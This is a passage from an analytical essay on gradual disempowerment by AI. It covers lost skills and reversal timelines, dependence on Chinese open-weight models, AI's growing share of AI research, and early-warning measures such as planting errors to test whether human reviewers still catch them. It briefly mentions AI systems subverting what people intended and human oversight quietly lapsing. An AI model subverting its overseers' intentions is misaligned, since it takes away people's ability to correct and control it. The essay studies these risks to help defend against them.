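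Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. The loss would matter if GPS failed and nobody had a substitute. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses and brought it back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could attack GPS. Dropping the subject was easy to reverse because the textbooks still existed and some officers could still teach it.

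Skills that people mostly learn on the job are harder to recover. Suppose an agency with 1,000 experts hands their work to AI and stops training new ones, and 15% of the remaining experts leave each year. The agency needs 500 experts to run without AI. Once it decides to reverse the handover, nobody else leaves, and each expert can train one newcomer every two years.

| Years before the agency decides to reverse | Experts left | Further years of training needed |
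|---|---|---|
| 4 | 522 | 0 |
| 8 | 272 | 2 |
| 12 | 142 | 4 |
| 20 | 39 | 8 |

Even after 20 years the agency can reverse the loss, but it has to rely on the AI for another eight years while it trains people. A government with an election every four years might not keep up the effort. In this example, reversal becomes slow and unattractive long before it becomes impossible, which supports Davidson if people have plenty of time and Kulveit if they don't. The decline in entry-level hiring described earlier would also slow reversal, even if experienced workers kept their jobs.

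### Depending on the system

Klarna's return to human customer service, described in the opening section, was an easy reversal. Customers noticed bad service immediately and could complain or leave. Plenty of people still knew how to do the job. Klarna also suffered much of the harm from its own mistake, and its managers could correct it without anyone else's permission.

American companies' use of Chinese AI models may be harder to undo. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published a joint report on this use (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Companies can download these "open-weight" models, run them on their own computers and adapt them. The models are cheap and nearly as good as the best American ones.

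The chairmen compare them to telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee gave an early warning about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. The government responded late, and Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace the equipment.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the warning as being that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, the chairmen give that time and cost for the general pattern that Huawei and ZTE followed. They say that replacing AI models "can take months of work", but that tracing them is much harder than finding a radio on a tower, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where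 it came from.

The delivery company DoorDash thought it could switch away from most of its Chinese AI models, but that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. The rental company Airbnb used Chinese models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls.

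Replacing one model at one company could take six months, and replacing models across a whole country could still take several years, especially if nobody has a list of what to replace. Neither company had paid the models' developers anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use the models. The supplier can also change the terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the committees cite reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

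However, the chairmen want American companies to replace these models with American ones, which would not return any decisions to people. Airbnb's guests, for example, would still talk to an AI. Switching suppliers is probably much easier than going back to human workers, because the new model fits into a business that already runs on AI. If switching suppliers takes six months for one system, a company that has closed its call centres and lost its trained staff would probably need longer to bring back human workers. Going back is also harder when more organisations have to do it together. A bank can bring back human loan officers by itself, but its customers gain little if the courts, insurers and credit agencies it deals with all work at a speed that only AI can match.

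### Opposition from those who gain

Some handovers will be hard to reverse because they benefit someone. In the earlier example of the welfare agency, the veto player who gained from drift could block any return to the original rule. Davidson says gradual disempowerment differs from a coup partly because no powerful group would be pushing for disempowerment. That may be true at the start, but officials who gain power by using AI and companies that sell it to governments would later have a lot to lose from a reversal.

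Opposition to withdrawing an AI system can also come from ordinary users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many people who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days because it wanted their subscriptions. Institutions' dependence on people normally makes them serve people, and here it made an AI system harder to withdraw.

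Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen again, since users tend to prefer conversations that carry more risk of disempowerment. A company that made its assistant less willing to settle people's moral questions might get worse ratings. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Using it to choose between answers barely changed how common disempowering ones were, so this part of the training did little to correct the problem.

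### How much people still do in AI research

AI research is a useful place to look for early signs of lost control, because a company that no longer understood how it built its AI would pass that problem on to everyone who used it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI research overall, and that people remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

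This is good evidence that DeepMind still needs its engineers. It is weaker evidence that they are in control, because "steer or contribute" can cover both designing a change and approving one after a quick look. A single figure also doesn't show a trend, and 88% would be much more worrying if the figure had been 98% a year earlier than if it had been stable.

Other evidence from the same autumn suggests the opposite. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published in late November, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The research organisation METR assessed Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between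 March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

The two companies measured different things, and there may also be real differences between them. But if the people closest to the work can disagree about whether AI has doubled the pace of research, a parliament is unlikely to notice a subtler change in who makes its decisions.

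### Measurements that would give early warning

Sienicki and Sienicki propose comparing what AI can do with people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They concede that neither has an agreed unit, and that a growing gap between the two may be harmless if the safeguards have ample spare capacity. Repeating narrower measurements every year is more practical.

How often people overrule the AI is an obvious but potentially misleading measure of whether decisions have been handed over. Suppose officials at a welfare agency review 1,000 AI decisions and correct only the wrong ones.

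| | AI's errors | Share the officials catch | Decisions they correct | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| The AI improves | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| The officials pay less attention | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 |

In the last two rows the officials correct the same number of decisions, but in one the system works better than ever and in the other human review has almost stopped working. The agency could tell the difference by secretly adding errors. If it planted 50, attentive officials would catch about 40 and inattentive ones about 8. Airports already test their staff similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. DeepMind's 88% would also be more informative if the company reported how many planted faults its engineers caught.

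An institution can plant errors to measure how often its staff notice them. To measure whether it has kept its skills, it could switch its AI off for a day each year and record how much of its work it could still do and how many people it had trained to do that work. To measure dependence, it could list the models it uses and estimate how long each would take to replace. It first needs to know what AI it is running, and one of the House report's sets of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

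*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measurements for AI research, including whether oversight keeps pace with it. It suggests tracking how much of a company's research spending goes on capital instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert what people intended. A rising capital share would show that people were becoming less necessary, and more subversion would show that they were becoming less effective. OpenAI has begun some of this tracking, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the use of AI agents inside the company relative to the cost of human labour, as well as where its researchers spend their time.

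None of this directly measures whether a whole society can still change course. The best way to find out is to record attempts to take decisions back from AI. For each attempt by a government, a court or a group of voters, researchers could note whether it succeeded, how long it took and who opposed it. If the typical reversal took six months in 2027 and three years in 2032, people would have a warning while reversal was still possible. Researchers should also watch for decisions that nobody tries to take back, because a record of attempts would miss a public that had stopped trying.

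Wages and living standards would give little warning of a handover, since both could rise until late in the process. Labour's share of income and the number of beginners that firms train should change earlier. The earliest warning would probably come from planting errors in an AI system's work to test whether people catch them, because people can stop checking the work years before anyone loses a job to the system.

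However, companies hold most of the information about AI research, and they have reasons to keep it secret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions mattered. The public therefore got an outside warning, which is much better than nothing, but other researchers can't fully check it.

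Measurements also have to start early enough to provide a baseline. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may not be typical. An agency that first tests its officials ten years after adopting AI won't know how many errors they used to catch.
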